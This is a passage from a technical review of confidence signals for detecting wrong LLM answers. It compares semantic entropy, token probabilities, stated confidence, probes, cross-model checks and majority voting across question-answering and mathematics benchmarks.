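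McCabe and colleagues combine this estimate with the eigenvalue score by taking the larger of the two. With ten samples, the corrected entropy was closer than the uncorrected entropy to a reference value from 100 samples in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. However, underestimating entropy only harms discrimination if it changes the ranking of the questions. Two estimates of the number of meanings detected errors better than the corrected entropy did, and better than all but one of the other text-only methods. A team can therefore rank questions well without calculating entropy.

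Ciosek and colleagues use token probabilities to get more information from each sample. Their Bayesian estimator starts with a range of plausible distributions over meanings and updates it with each answer. It also rules out any distribution that gives a meaning less probability than the combined probability of its observed wordings. For example, if the model assigned 0.35 to "Canberra" and 0.25 to "It is Canberra", their shared meaning must have a probability of at least 0.60.

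This makes even one sample informative. If the only answer has a probability close to 1, the entropy must be close to 0. With one sample, the discrete formula always gives 0, so it can't rank questions. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA.

| Samples | Discrete semantic entropy | Bayesian estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.699 | 0.768 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.792 |

The estimator can also vary the number of samples per question. It keeps sampling until the uncertainty in its entropy estimate is small enough, so difficult questions get more samples than easy ones. On average across datasets, it needed 41% fewer samples to reach the same AUROC as the earlier estimators. It requires token probabilities and a small training set (200 prompts in these experiments) to learn how many distinct meanings the answers to a question usually have.

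Extra samples helped some models much more than others. On TriviaQA, the AUROC for Llama 3.2 rose from 0.614 with the probability of a single low-temperature answer to 0.792 with the Bayesian estimator and five samples. For the 24-billion-parameter Mistral, it rose from 0.672 to 0.691. Ciosek and colleagues judged correctness by word overlap, which can favour sequence probability, so Mistral's gain may be larger than measured.

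*SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) proposes another way to estimate the probability of unseen answers when only the model's text is available. In simulations with ten samples, it estimated entropy more accurately than most alternatives. A variant ranked third on overall AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" all ten times. The majority share is 1 and the entropy is 0, exactly as they would be for ten answers of "Canberra". Both measures depend only on how much the answers vary, so they cannot flag an error that the model repeats in every sample.

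Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They generated a greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 for each question. They counted a wrong greedy answer as self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same thing. They then measured how well several signals separated correct answers from each kind of error, using equal numbers of each. The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict errors from a model's internal activations.

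| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on other errors. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, because a correct answer ties with such an error when all its samples agree and ranks below it when any disagree. If 90% of the correct answers had full agreement, AUROC would be 0.45.

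The results for the other signals are more informative, because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't force them to fail. P(True) beat semantic entropy on these errors in seven of the eight combinations, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.75. AUROCs for token probability ranged from 0.46 to 0.63. Asking the model to check its answer can therefore reveal some errors that repeated sampling misses, though not reliably.

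Tan and colleagues also counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. Measuring agreement therefore fails to detect a larger share of their errors.

The AUROC of agreement can fall even as a model improves, if self-consistent errors become a larger share of its errors. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 50 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 100 and 50. Self-consistent errors are then a seventh of the small model's errors and a third of the larger model's. If agreement has an AUROC of 0.88 for separating correct answers from inconsistent errors and 0.46 for separating them from self-consistent errors in both models, the overall AUROC is 0.82 for the small model and 0.74 for the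 larger one.

The count of self-consistent errors depends partly on the temperature, since some answers that never changed at 0.5 might vary at 1. Rewording the question does not reliably change a repeated wrong answer. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested models with reworded and reordered prompts, and 5.24% of its 23,170 observations were highly consistent but wrong. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three versions of the prompt. Reasoning may make repeated errors more common. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when a model's reasoning mode was on.

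### Checking with a second model

Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made one, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to repeat the same error. Tan and colleagues therefore give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, and train another probe on the second model's activations. The final error score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores:

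score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

They choose λ on validation data. Adding the second model improved AUROC on self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.10. The method needs only one pass through the second model and no new samples.

Part of the gain probably comes from the second model being more capable. When Qwen2.5 72B checked answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the best λ was 1, so the first model's probe contributed nothing. In that situation, a team might do better to have the larger model answer instead. But Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from another family, also raised the AUROC for the 7B model's answers from 0.825 to 0.845, although its own probe scored only 0.813.

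The method requires a set of answers labelled right or wrong and access to both models' activations, which most commercial interfaces do not provide. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a simpler check, which measures how low a probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer. This requires no labels or repeated samples, but the second model must return probabilities for text it did not generate.

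A team that can see only a model's text can ask a second model the same question and compare answers. This check misses errors that both models make. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude share errors on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but the comparison covered only 46 questions and was not statistically significant. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same answer, and the answer key marked it wrong, on 6 of 198 GPQA questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six were grading mistakes. In one of the others, all four models linked an absorption line to a well-known signal from hydrogen, while the key's answer was the cold gas between stars.

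## Short factual and multiple-choice questions

Many of the studies described so far used questions whose answer is a name, a phrase or an option letter, because such answers are quick to sample and fairly easy to grade. Their results still differ on which signal ranks these answers best, partly because of how each study computed its signals and partly because of the questions it used.

### Names and phrases

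In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared confidence signals on four small open-weight models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. TriviaQA was the easiest, with 52% to 72% of answers right. BioASQ has biomedical questions based on research abstracts, and MedicalQA turns multiple-choice medical questions into open ones. For each question, the study graded one answer drawn at temperature 0.1 and computed semantic entropy from ten others drawn at temperature 1. The AUROCs are averages over the four models.

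| Signal | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Length-normalized sequence probability | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |

The correctness probe reads the model's activations just before it starts writing. It learned from about 700 labelled answers per model and dataset.

Semantic entropy ranked first on all three datasets, but its lead over sequence probability on TriviaQA ranged from 0.04 for Ministral to 0.25 for Gemma. On MedicalQA, the models answered only 17% to 23% of the questions correctly, so a team would do better to find another model than to rank the answers for review.

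Hobelsberger and colleagues found the opposite order for one of the same models, Llama 3.2 3B, on TriviaQA. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.841 and agreement had 0.793, whereas Phillips and colleagues measured 0.664 for sequence probability and 0.884 for semantic entropy. The two studies used different methods. Hobelsberger and colleagues multiplied the token probabilities without normalizing for length, and measured agreement as the average pairwise similarity of five samples drawn at temperature 0.7. They also applied the two signals to different sets of answers.

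*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it tested all its signals on the same answers. On 539 questions with one right answer each, the average PRR over five models was 0.589 for semantic entropy, 0.580 for sequence probability and 0.556 for length-normalized sequence probability. These averages are close, so neither of the large gaps on TriviaQA is likely to hold in general. Length normalization lowered PRR more for some models than for others, including a drop from 0.594 to 0.503 for Llama 3.1 8B. It could therefore explain part of the conflict between the results for Llama 3.2 3B, though probably not all of it.

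Hobelsberger and colleagues also tried to improve stated confidence by asking the model five times for an answer and a confidence. Their score divides the total confidence stated for the majority answer by the total across all five replies. If three replies give one answer at 90% and two give another at 80%, the score is 270/430 = 0.63. On SQuAD, AUROC rose from 0.573 for a single reply to 0.746, but it fell slightly on TriviaQA and BoolQ. The drop may occur because the score is always 1 when all five replies agree, so the stated confidences can't help rank those answers.

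### What a probe added

Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen's TriviaQA answers had a semantic entropy of zero, including a sizeable number of wrong ones. These are the self-consistent errors described earlier. The correctness probe gave different scores to answers that tied at zero, and the wrong ones often looked riskier. The study therefore combined the two signals with a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

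| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The paper reports consistent improvements in AUROC over the entropy-based signals on all three datasets, but its detailed results don't support this for semantic entropy. Adding the probe raised AUROC in only 5 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the average fell from 0.760 to 0.744 on BioASQ and from 0.702 to 0.691 on MedicalQA. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so many of the individual differences could be noise. The combination may also give the probe too much weight, because the weights were fitted on the probe's own training questions, where its predictions look better than they would on new questions.

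AUROC doesn't capture one benefit of the probe. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved the risk-coverage curve, reducing its excess area over that of a perfect ranking from 0.132 to 0.114. About half of Ministral's answers on this dataset were wrong, and semantic entropy alone could not bring the error rate among accepted answers below 15% without rejecting nearly all answers. The probe lowered that limit by separating some of the errors from the correct answers at the top of the ranking. A team that accepts only a model's most confident answers may therefore want a probe even if AUROC doesn't improve, provided it has labelled answers and access to the model's activations.

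### Questions about tables

In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) tested five larger models on questions about tables. The answers are usually short, but finding them can require counting rows or comparing values. Voss tested stated confidence, P(True), and a form of agreement that needs no random sampling. To measure this agreement, Voss wrote each table in four formats (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV), asked the same question about each version at temperature 0, and counted how many answers matched the most common one. The table's contents are the same in every format, so a different answer suggests that the model is reacting to the layout.

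The AUROCs below are for WikiTableQuestions, which uses tables from Wikipedia. A dash means that Voss did not run the combination.

| Model | Stated confidence | P(True) | Agreement across formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.812 | 0.507 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.664 | 0.608 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.568 | 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.543 | – | 0.753 |
| GPT-4o | 0.522 | – | 0.782 |

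For Llama, ordinary agreement among five samples scored 0.752, about the same as agreement across formats.

P(True) ranged from 0.51 to 0.61, little better than chance. Voss describes P(True) as a "self-assessed probability", so it may not be the token probability that Kadavath and colleagues used. Stated confidence did as badly for three of the five models, mainly because they nearly always stated high confidence. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 99.5%, but it was right 76% of the time. Gemini's stated confidence averaged 89%, which left more room for low scores on doubtful answers.

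Gemini's 0.812 is the best result in the table, but it did not hold on a second dataset, TableBench, where no method got more than 43% of the answers right. There, Gemini's stated confidence scored 0.756, while agreement among five samples scored 0.814. Gemini's P(True) fell to 0.423, which means wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Agreement also scored highest for Llama (0.854) and GPT-4o-mini (0.828).

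Stated confidence scored an average of 0.72 over the five models on TableBench, so Voss's conclusion that stated confidence and P(True) "do not work" for questions about tables is too strong. Agreement was still the safer choice for these models, though some of its lead may come from being scored on different answers. Agreement applies to the majority answer, and on WikiTableQuestions, Llama's majority answers were right 80% of the time, compared with 69% for the answers that came with a stated confidence.

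### Several right answers and missing details

Agreement measures count every difference in meaning between samples as uncertainty. If a question has several right answers, an accurate model may give different ones across samples. Asked to name a desert animal, it might answer "camel" four times, "scorpion" three times and "fennec fox" three times. All ten answers are right, but the majority share is 0.4 and the semantic entropy is 1.09. Sequence probability has the same problem. If a model divides its probability equally among N right answers, none can have a probability above 1/N.

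Samples can also differ because the question is ambiguous, as in the Super Bowl example. But the model may interpret an ambiguous question the same way every time, and then the samples will agree even if the user meant something else.

Goloburda and colleagues measured both problems by writing three versions of each of their 539 questions. The first version has one right answer. The second accepts any answer from a list, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a necessary detail. Replies to it counted as right only if they asked for clarification or declined to answer. GPT-5 drafted the versions and people checked them. The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, so nearly all their replies to those questions counted as errors.

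The table gives the average PRR over the five models. The last two columns come from mixed sets of questions.

| Signal | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer + ambiguous | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Similarity to other samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
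| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Every signal did worse on average when questions had several right answers, but the effect differed greatly between models. The PRR of semantic entropy rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.611 to 0.640, and hardly changed for Qwen2.5 14B. It fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.454 to 0.252 for GPT-4.1. One possible reason is that the more capable models can produce more of the valid answers, so more of the variation in their samples is between correct answers.

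The answer lists may also be incomplete. Questions with several acceptable answers should be easier, and the three smaller models' accuracy rose by 6 to 8 percentage points on them. But Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 84.6%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 94.8% to 91.8%. Some of the answers marked wrong for these two models may be valid but missing from the lists, and a confidence signal should not rank valid answers low.

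The main problem with ambiguous questions was false confidence. The models usually chose one reading and kept to it. Their uncertainty scores were generally lower than for wrong answers to clear questions, so a reviewer who started with the least confident answers would reach many of these replies late or not at all.

A team can avoid some of these problems by asking for the earliest, largest or current example, which often leaves one right answer. If a question has to stay open, low agreement is a poor reason to send an answer to review. If a question is vague, the system should ask the user to clarify it before scoring any answers, because high agreement does not show that the model understood what the user meant.

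### How lucky guesses limit AUROC

When a model guesses on a multiple-choice test, its confidence should be no higher for lucky guesses than for unlucky ones. This limits AUROC, and Althoubi derives the limit from the model's accuracy and the number of options.

Let a be the accuracy and c the chance that a random guess is right, which is 0.25 with four options. Assume that the model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest. Its accuracy is then

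a = K + (1 − K)c, which gives K = (a − c)/(1 − c).

A randomly chosen right answer is one the model knew with probability K/a, and an ideal signal always ranks such an answer above a wrong one. Otherwise it is a lucky guess, with probability (1 − K)c/a. The wrong answers are all guesses too, so the signal can only rank the lucky guess higher half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

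ceiling = K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a).

Althoubi tested agreement among eight samples on the 198 four-option GPQA questions. If Gemma 3 12B either knew an answer or guessed at random, its accuracy of 0.386 would mean that it knew a share K = (0.386 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.181 of the answers. Out of 1,000 questions, it would know 181 and guess on the other 819, getting about 205 of those right, so more than half of its 386 right answers would be lucky guesses. The ceiling on AUROC is the known share of right answers plus half the guessed share, or 0.470 + 0.265 = 0.735.

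Agreement had an observed AUROC of 0.605. Chance is 0.5 and the ceiling was 0.735 rather than 1, so agreement achieved 45% of the possible improvement over chance. The last column of the table below gives this percentage for several models.

| Model | Accuracy | Ceiling | Observed AUROC | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.386 | 0.735 | 0.605 | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 0.508 | 0.838 | 0.735 | 70% |
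| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 0.629 | 0.902 | 0.742 | 60% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.613 | 0.895 | 0.800 | 76% |

Gemma had the lowest result of the eight models Althoubi tested, though it is not as poor as it first looks. Turning on reasoning barely changed Qwen's AUROC but raised the maximum possible AUROC, so agreement fell further short of it.

The ceiling assumes that the model's guesses are right at the chance rate. A model that always repeats the same arbitrary choice also fits this assumption. If the model can narrow down the answer, for example by ruling out two options, the true limit is lower than the formula gives.

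Misconceptions have the opposite effect. If the model consistently picks a tempting wrong option on some questions, it does worse than chance on those and must answer more of the others without guessing to reach the same accuracy. Suppose Gemma always picked a tempting wrong option on 100 of the 1,000 questions. An ideal signal that ranked those errors below the guesses could reach an AUROC of 0.81. Real signals would probably miss many of them, since models tend to be confident in answers based on misconceptions. All 16 of Althoubi's AUROCs on multiple-choice tests were at least 0.094 below their ceilings, which is consistent with the assumption but doesn't prove it.

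The ceiling is the same for every signal that scores the same answers, so it cannot change which signal is best. It matters when comparing AUROCs from different tests. With ten options instead of four, a model with Gemma's accuracy would have a ceiling of 0.91. The ceiling would be 0.87 for yes-or-no questions answered with 79% accuracy, as in Hobelsberger's test of sequence probability on BoolQ. Open questions that ask for names have a ceiling close to 1, because a random guess is almost never right. The answer format may therefore partly explain why sequence probability ranked answers worse on BoolQ than on TriviaQA.

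### Which signal to try first

When answers are names or phrases, a reasonable first choice is the share of about ten sampled answers that mean the same as the submitted one. Agreement-based measures ranked first or close to first in most of these comparisons, and they need only the model's text output. If the interface also returns token probabilities, the sequence probability of the submitted answer is also worth computing, since it requires no extra calls. If sequence probability ranks a set of labelled answers about as well as agreement does, the team can skip the extra samples.

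Which signal works better can change with a more capable model. On Goloburda's questions with one right answer, stated confidence had a PRR of 0.855 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.454 for semantic entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy did better, with 0.611 compared with 0.427 for stated confidence. GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on these questions, so the size of its gap is uncertain, but asking for a number takes so little computation that it is worth testing first with a large model. If the sampled answers fully agree on many of the labelled errors, more samples won't help, and the team needs a probe or a second model.

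For multiple-choice questions, the confidence signal to try first depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. If it replies with a letter straight away, the first choice should be the normalized probability of that letter. Sampling at temperature 1 draws letters according to their probabilities, so one call that returns the probability of each option gives the same information without the randomness. If the model reasons first, the letter's probability is usually close to 1 by the time the model writes it, and agreement across separate runs is a better starting point. The order of the options should change between runs, with the letters mapped back afterwards. Althoubi cites an experiment in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of majority answers from 0.50 to 0.29, which suggests that some of the runs had agreed because of an option's position.

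## Agreement on final answers in mathematics

Agreement between samples works best as a confidence signal when right answers match each other and wrong answers differ. On multiple-choice questions, wrong answers often match because there are only a few wrong options to pick. If five samples are wrong on a four-option question, at least two of them must match. When a mathematics problem asks for a number and lists no options, different mistakes often lead to different answers. One sample may drop a minus sign, another may count a case twice, and a third may stop a step early. The right answer is also short, and software can usually convert it to a standard form, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer.

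### From written solutions to a vote

Computing agreement on a mathematics problem takes three steps, and each can introduce errors.

The first step is to extract the final answer from each solution. Researchers usually prompt the model to put it in a box or after a fixed phrase. If the answer isn't marked this way and the software takes the last number in the text, it may pick up an intermediate result. Some solutions hit the token limit before they reach an answer. When Althoubi ran Qwen3 8B with its reasoning mode on, 9.2% of its samples on AIME, a difficult American school competition, reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. On MATH-500, a set of mostly easier problems, about 0.5% did. Dropping the unfinished samples can inflate agreement, as described earlier.

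The second step is normalization, which converts equivalent answers to one form. Suppose eight samples give 1/2 three times, 0.5 twice, 2/4 once and 2 twice. The majority share is 3/8 if the software compares the answers as written and 6/8 if it converts the fractions to decimals first. Missing these matches lowers the scores of right answers. A rule that removes too much can also raise the scores of wrong answers by treating different answers as the same. For example, stripping units would match 5 cm with 5 m, and removing brackets and commas would turn the point (1, 2) into 12.

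The code that checks whether sampled answers agree often also compares them with the answer key. If it marks a correct answer wrong because of its form, the model may well have used that form in every sample. The result looks like a self-consistent error, so it makes sense to read the unanimous "errors" by hand before concluding that the confidence signal failed.

Multiple-choice answers need cleaning too. One of Althoubi's models appeared to give 20 different answers on a four-option test because some of its replies matched none of the options. After Althoubi removed those replies, four different answers remained.

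The last step is to count the votes, which requires rules for ties and for samples without an answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found problems with both while rechecking earlier results. One script had counted "unparseable" as an answer, which won the vote on one question with 33 of 65 samples. The paper had also said that the code broke ties at random, but it chose the first tied answer in alphabetical order. Breaking the ties at random 5,000 times gave accuracies from 36.2% to 38.3% on 198 questions. Ties should be more common with eight samples than with the 64 that Bahuguna used.

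### How often wrong answers match

Althoubi's study measures how much wrong answers differ from one another, and whether reasoning changes this. It tests Qwen3, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace using the same weights, so differences in training data or model size can't explain a difference between the two modes.

Althoubi tested Qwen3 8B and 32B in both modes, the reasoning models Olmo 3 Think 7B and 32B, and Gemma 3 12B and 27B, which are not reasoning models. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times at temperature 0.6. The open-ended mathematics problems came from MATH-500, AIME (90 problems) and AMC (83 problems from an easier competition). The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA (198 questions) and MMLU-Pro (300 questions).

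The main measure is the collision index, which is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples, nₐ is the number that gave the wrong answer a, and the sum covers each distinct wrong answer. Suppose three of eight samples are right and the other five give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. The index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.30, and 12 ties with the right answer at three votes each. If all five wrong answers differed, the index would be 0 and the right answer would win. If four of them were 12, the index would be 0.60 and the right answer would lose by four votes to three. Three of the eight samples are right in every case, but the result of the vote depends on how the errors are distributed.

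The table gives the average index over problems with at least two wrong samples.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

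Wrong answers matched much less often in mathematics than on the multiple-choice tests, except on AMC at 32B with reasoning on. They still matched far more often than they would by chance. On MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 30% to 51% of the time, probably because some mistakes are much easier to make than others.

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. Part of the rise could occur because the index covers different problems when reasoning is on. The 8B model made at least two errors on only 25 MATH-500 problems with reasoning on, compared with 117 with it off, and those 25 are probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. For the 8B model on MATH-500, reasoning raised it from 0.374 to 0.457, but only 21 problems qualified.

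The evidence for mathematics is mostly that these results point in the same direction. All five confidence intervals for the shared mathematics problems included zero, and all the comparisons involve two sizes of the same model. Results from the other models add some support. Althoubi predicted in advance that reasoning models would score above 0.45 on MATH-500 and the others below it, and all eight results matched.

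Althoubi also reports that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers the 8B model gave on MATH-500 from 522 to 339. This is weaker evidence, because reasoning also cut the number of wrong samples from about 622 to 171 out of 4,000. Fewer errors would produce fewer distinct answers even if the remaining errors were just as scattered.

### How well agreement ranks the answers

If wrong answers match more often, more of them will have high agreement, and agreement should rank them less well. The AUROCs for Qwen3 fit this expectation:

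| Model | Problems | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| 8B | Other four benchmarks | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| 32B | MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| 32B | Other four benchmarks | 0.893 | 0.830 |

Agreement ranks answers on MATH-500 very well in both modes, and much better than it did on GPQA.

The difference between reasoning on and reasoning off is less certain. With reasoning on, the 8B model's majority answer was wrong on only 18 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, so a few errors can shift the AUROC noticeably. The figures for the other benchmarks pool very different tests. With reasoning off, the 8B model got 19% of its AIME samples right and 76% of its MMLU-Pro samples, so agreement could have a high AUROC partly because it is lower on AIME answers than on MMLU-Pro answers. With reasoning on, the two accuracies were closer, at 72% and 83%, so pooling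 could raise the AUROC less. When the five benchmarks are taken separately, agreement did better with reasoning off on only three.

Even if the drop in AUROC is real, it is not a reason to turn reasoning off. Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half of the usable samples were right. The vote can easily go wrong on these problems, whereas it almost never chose a wrong answer when most samples were right. Reasoning reduced the share of such problems in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. For the 8B model, the share fell from 11.4% to 3.4% on MATH-500 and from 79.8% to 17.0% on AIME.

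AUGRC can be calculated from accuracy and AUROC using the formula given earlier. If the AUROCs above apply to the majority answers, the 8B model's AUGRC on MATH-500 is about 0.010 with reasoning off and 0.003 with it on. A team would have far fewer errors to find with reasoning on.

Voting also seems to raise reasoning models' accuracy by less, but only because they have fewer errors to correct. Going from one sample to a vote among eight raised the 8B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it on. The vote removed just under a third of the errors in both modes.

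### When voting lowers accuracy

Bahuguna studied what happens when the most common answer is wrong. The study used the 198 questions from GPQA, which are multiple-choice science questions, not open-ended mathematics. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. A majority vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

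The backfire rate is mostly the share of questions on which the model favours a wrong option, and voting can raise average accuracy even when that rate is high. Suppose that on one question, 20% of a model's samples are right and 60% give the same wrong option. A single sample is right 20% of the time, but a majority vote over 64 samples almost never is. On another question, 60% of the samples are right, and voting raises accuracy to nearly 100%. Voting backfires on one of the two questions, yet average accuracy rises from 40% to about 50%. Voting also raised the overall accuracy of Bahuguna's models, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

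The ranking results are more worrying for a review team. The table shows how often the majority answer was right at each level of agreement.

| Share of samples that agreed | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement was a weak sign of a correct answer for Qwen and no sign at all for Llama. Bahuguna calls this failure unexplained. Neither model is a reasoning model, so guessing is more likely to be part of the explanation than Althoubi's suggested cause, which is that reasoning concentrates errors. Althoubi's formula for lucky guesses, given earlier, would limit AUROC to about 0.71 for Qwen's majority answers and 0.63 for Llama's.

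Agreement still saved computation. Bahuguna tried a rule that accepts the majority answer when at least six of the first eight samples agree, and otherwise votes among 64. Its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always voting among 64, and it used 29% to 37% fewer samples.

Bahuguna's paper is now in its third version and lists 24 corrections and disclosures. The first version attributed the failures of agreement and token entropy to a single cause, that confidence does not track correctness. The second withdrew this explanation, partly because an entropy averaged over about 600 tokens mostly reflects the wording of the solution. The third withdrew its support for a method of choosing the number of samples, after the reported results were not reproduced in enough reruns. It keeps the main result, that voting lowered accuracy on 112 of the 198 questions for Qwen, and on 109 to 113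 when ties were broken at random. Workshop reviewers accepted the first version, but nobody has peer-reviewed the later material.

### Why a good signal may not improve the vote

Giving confident samples more weight can fail to correct a wrong majority vote even when the confidence scores have a high AUROC, because voting compares only samples of the same problem.

Suppose a model answers an easy problem and a hard one eight times each. On the easy problem, seven samples are right, and all eight have a confidence of 0.9. On the hard problem, two samples are right, and all eight have a confidence of 0.6. Across the 16 samples, confidence has an AUROC of 0.82, since most of the right answers come from the easy problem. But the eight votes on each problem have equal weight, so a confidence-weighted vote and a plain vote give the same answer.

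Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on five benchmarks with the eight models, for a total of 280 combinations. Six of the methods each used a single signal, such as length or token probability, and the seventh was trained to combine all six signals. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

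The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The average improvement on the largest benchmark was 0.15 percentage points. A small real benefit is possible, but these tests could not have detected it reliably. Althoubi tested only weighting, so a method that discards low-confidence samples before the vote might do better.

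ATOKEN-probability signal that helps separate correct from incorrect answers across questions can fail to do so among samples of the same question. For each of Qwen2.5 7B's samples, Bahuguna computed the gap in log-probability between the option the model chose and the next best one. Across all questions, the gap exceeded 10 for 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones, a small but real difference. Among samples of the same question, there was no detectable difference. Even samples that disagreed with the majority had a median gap of at least 20.4, which means odds of hundreds of millions to one in favour of the chosen letter. This is consistent with the earlier point that a letter written after reasoning usually has a probability close to 1.

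Other signals may do better within a problem. Bahuguna credits Taubenfeld and colleagues with first drawing this distinction, and reports that all the signals they tested could separate right from wrong samples of the same question to some degree. Bahuguna also describes how Iwase and colleagues cut solutions short and had the model finish them again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the model returned to the original answer more often when the original solution was right than when it was wrong.

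Althoubi concludes that researchers should evaluate confidence signals on decisions, not on discrimination. But a review team has to decide which problems to check, and that decision depends on how well the signal ranks different problems. A signal that cannot improve the vote may still help the team find the problems where the vote was wrong.

### The length of the solution

Solution length, measured in tokens, is an alternative to agreement that takes less compute because it needs only one sample. Models tend to write more on problems that are hard for them, so a longer solution counts as less confident.

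Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics in Althoubi's tests, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. On MATH-500, it came fairly close to agreement:

| Qwen3 model | Length | Agreement among eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning off | 0.838 | 0.952 |
| 8B, reasoning on | 0.868 | 0.918 |
| 32B, reasoning off | 0.854 | 0.956 |
| 32B, reasoning on | 0.865 | 0.939 |

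With reasoning on, AUROC was 0.05 to 0.07 lower for length. Token probabilities can also provide a signal from a single solution. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* reports AUROCs of up to 0.807 on grade-school mathematics and logic problems, based on how uncertainty changes over a solution.

Unfinished solutions may inflate the results for length. They are the longest by definition, and Althoubi's accuracy figures count samples without an answer as wrong. For Qwen3 8B with reasoning on, samples without an answer made up 28% of the errors on AIME and about 11% on MATH-500. If the AUROCs include them, they overstate how well length detects errors that aren't already obvious from a missing answer.

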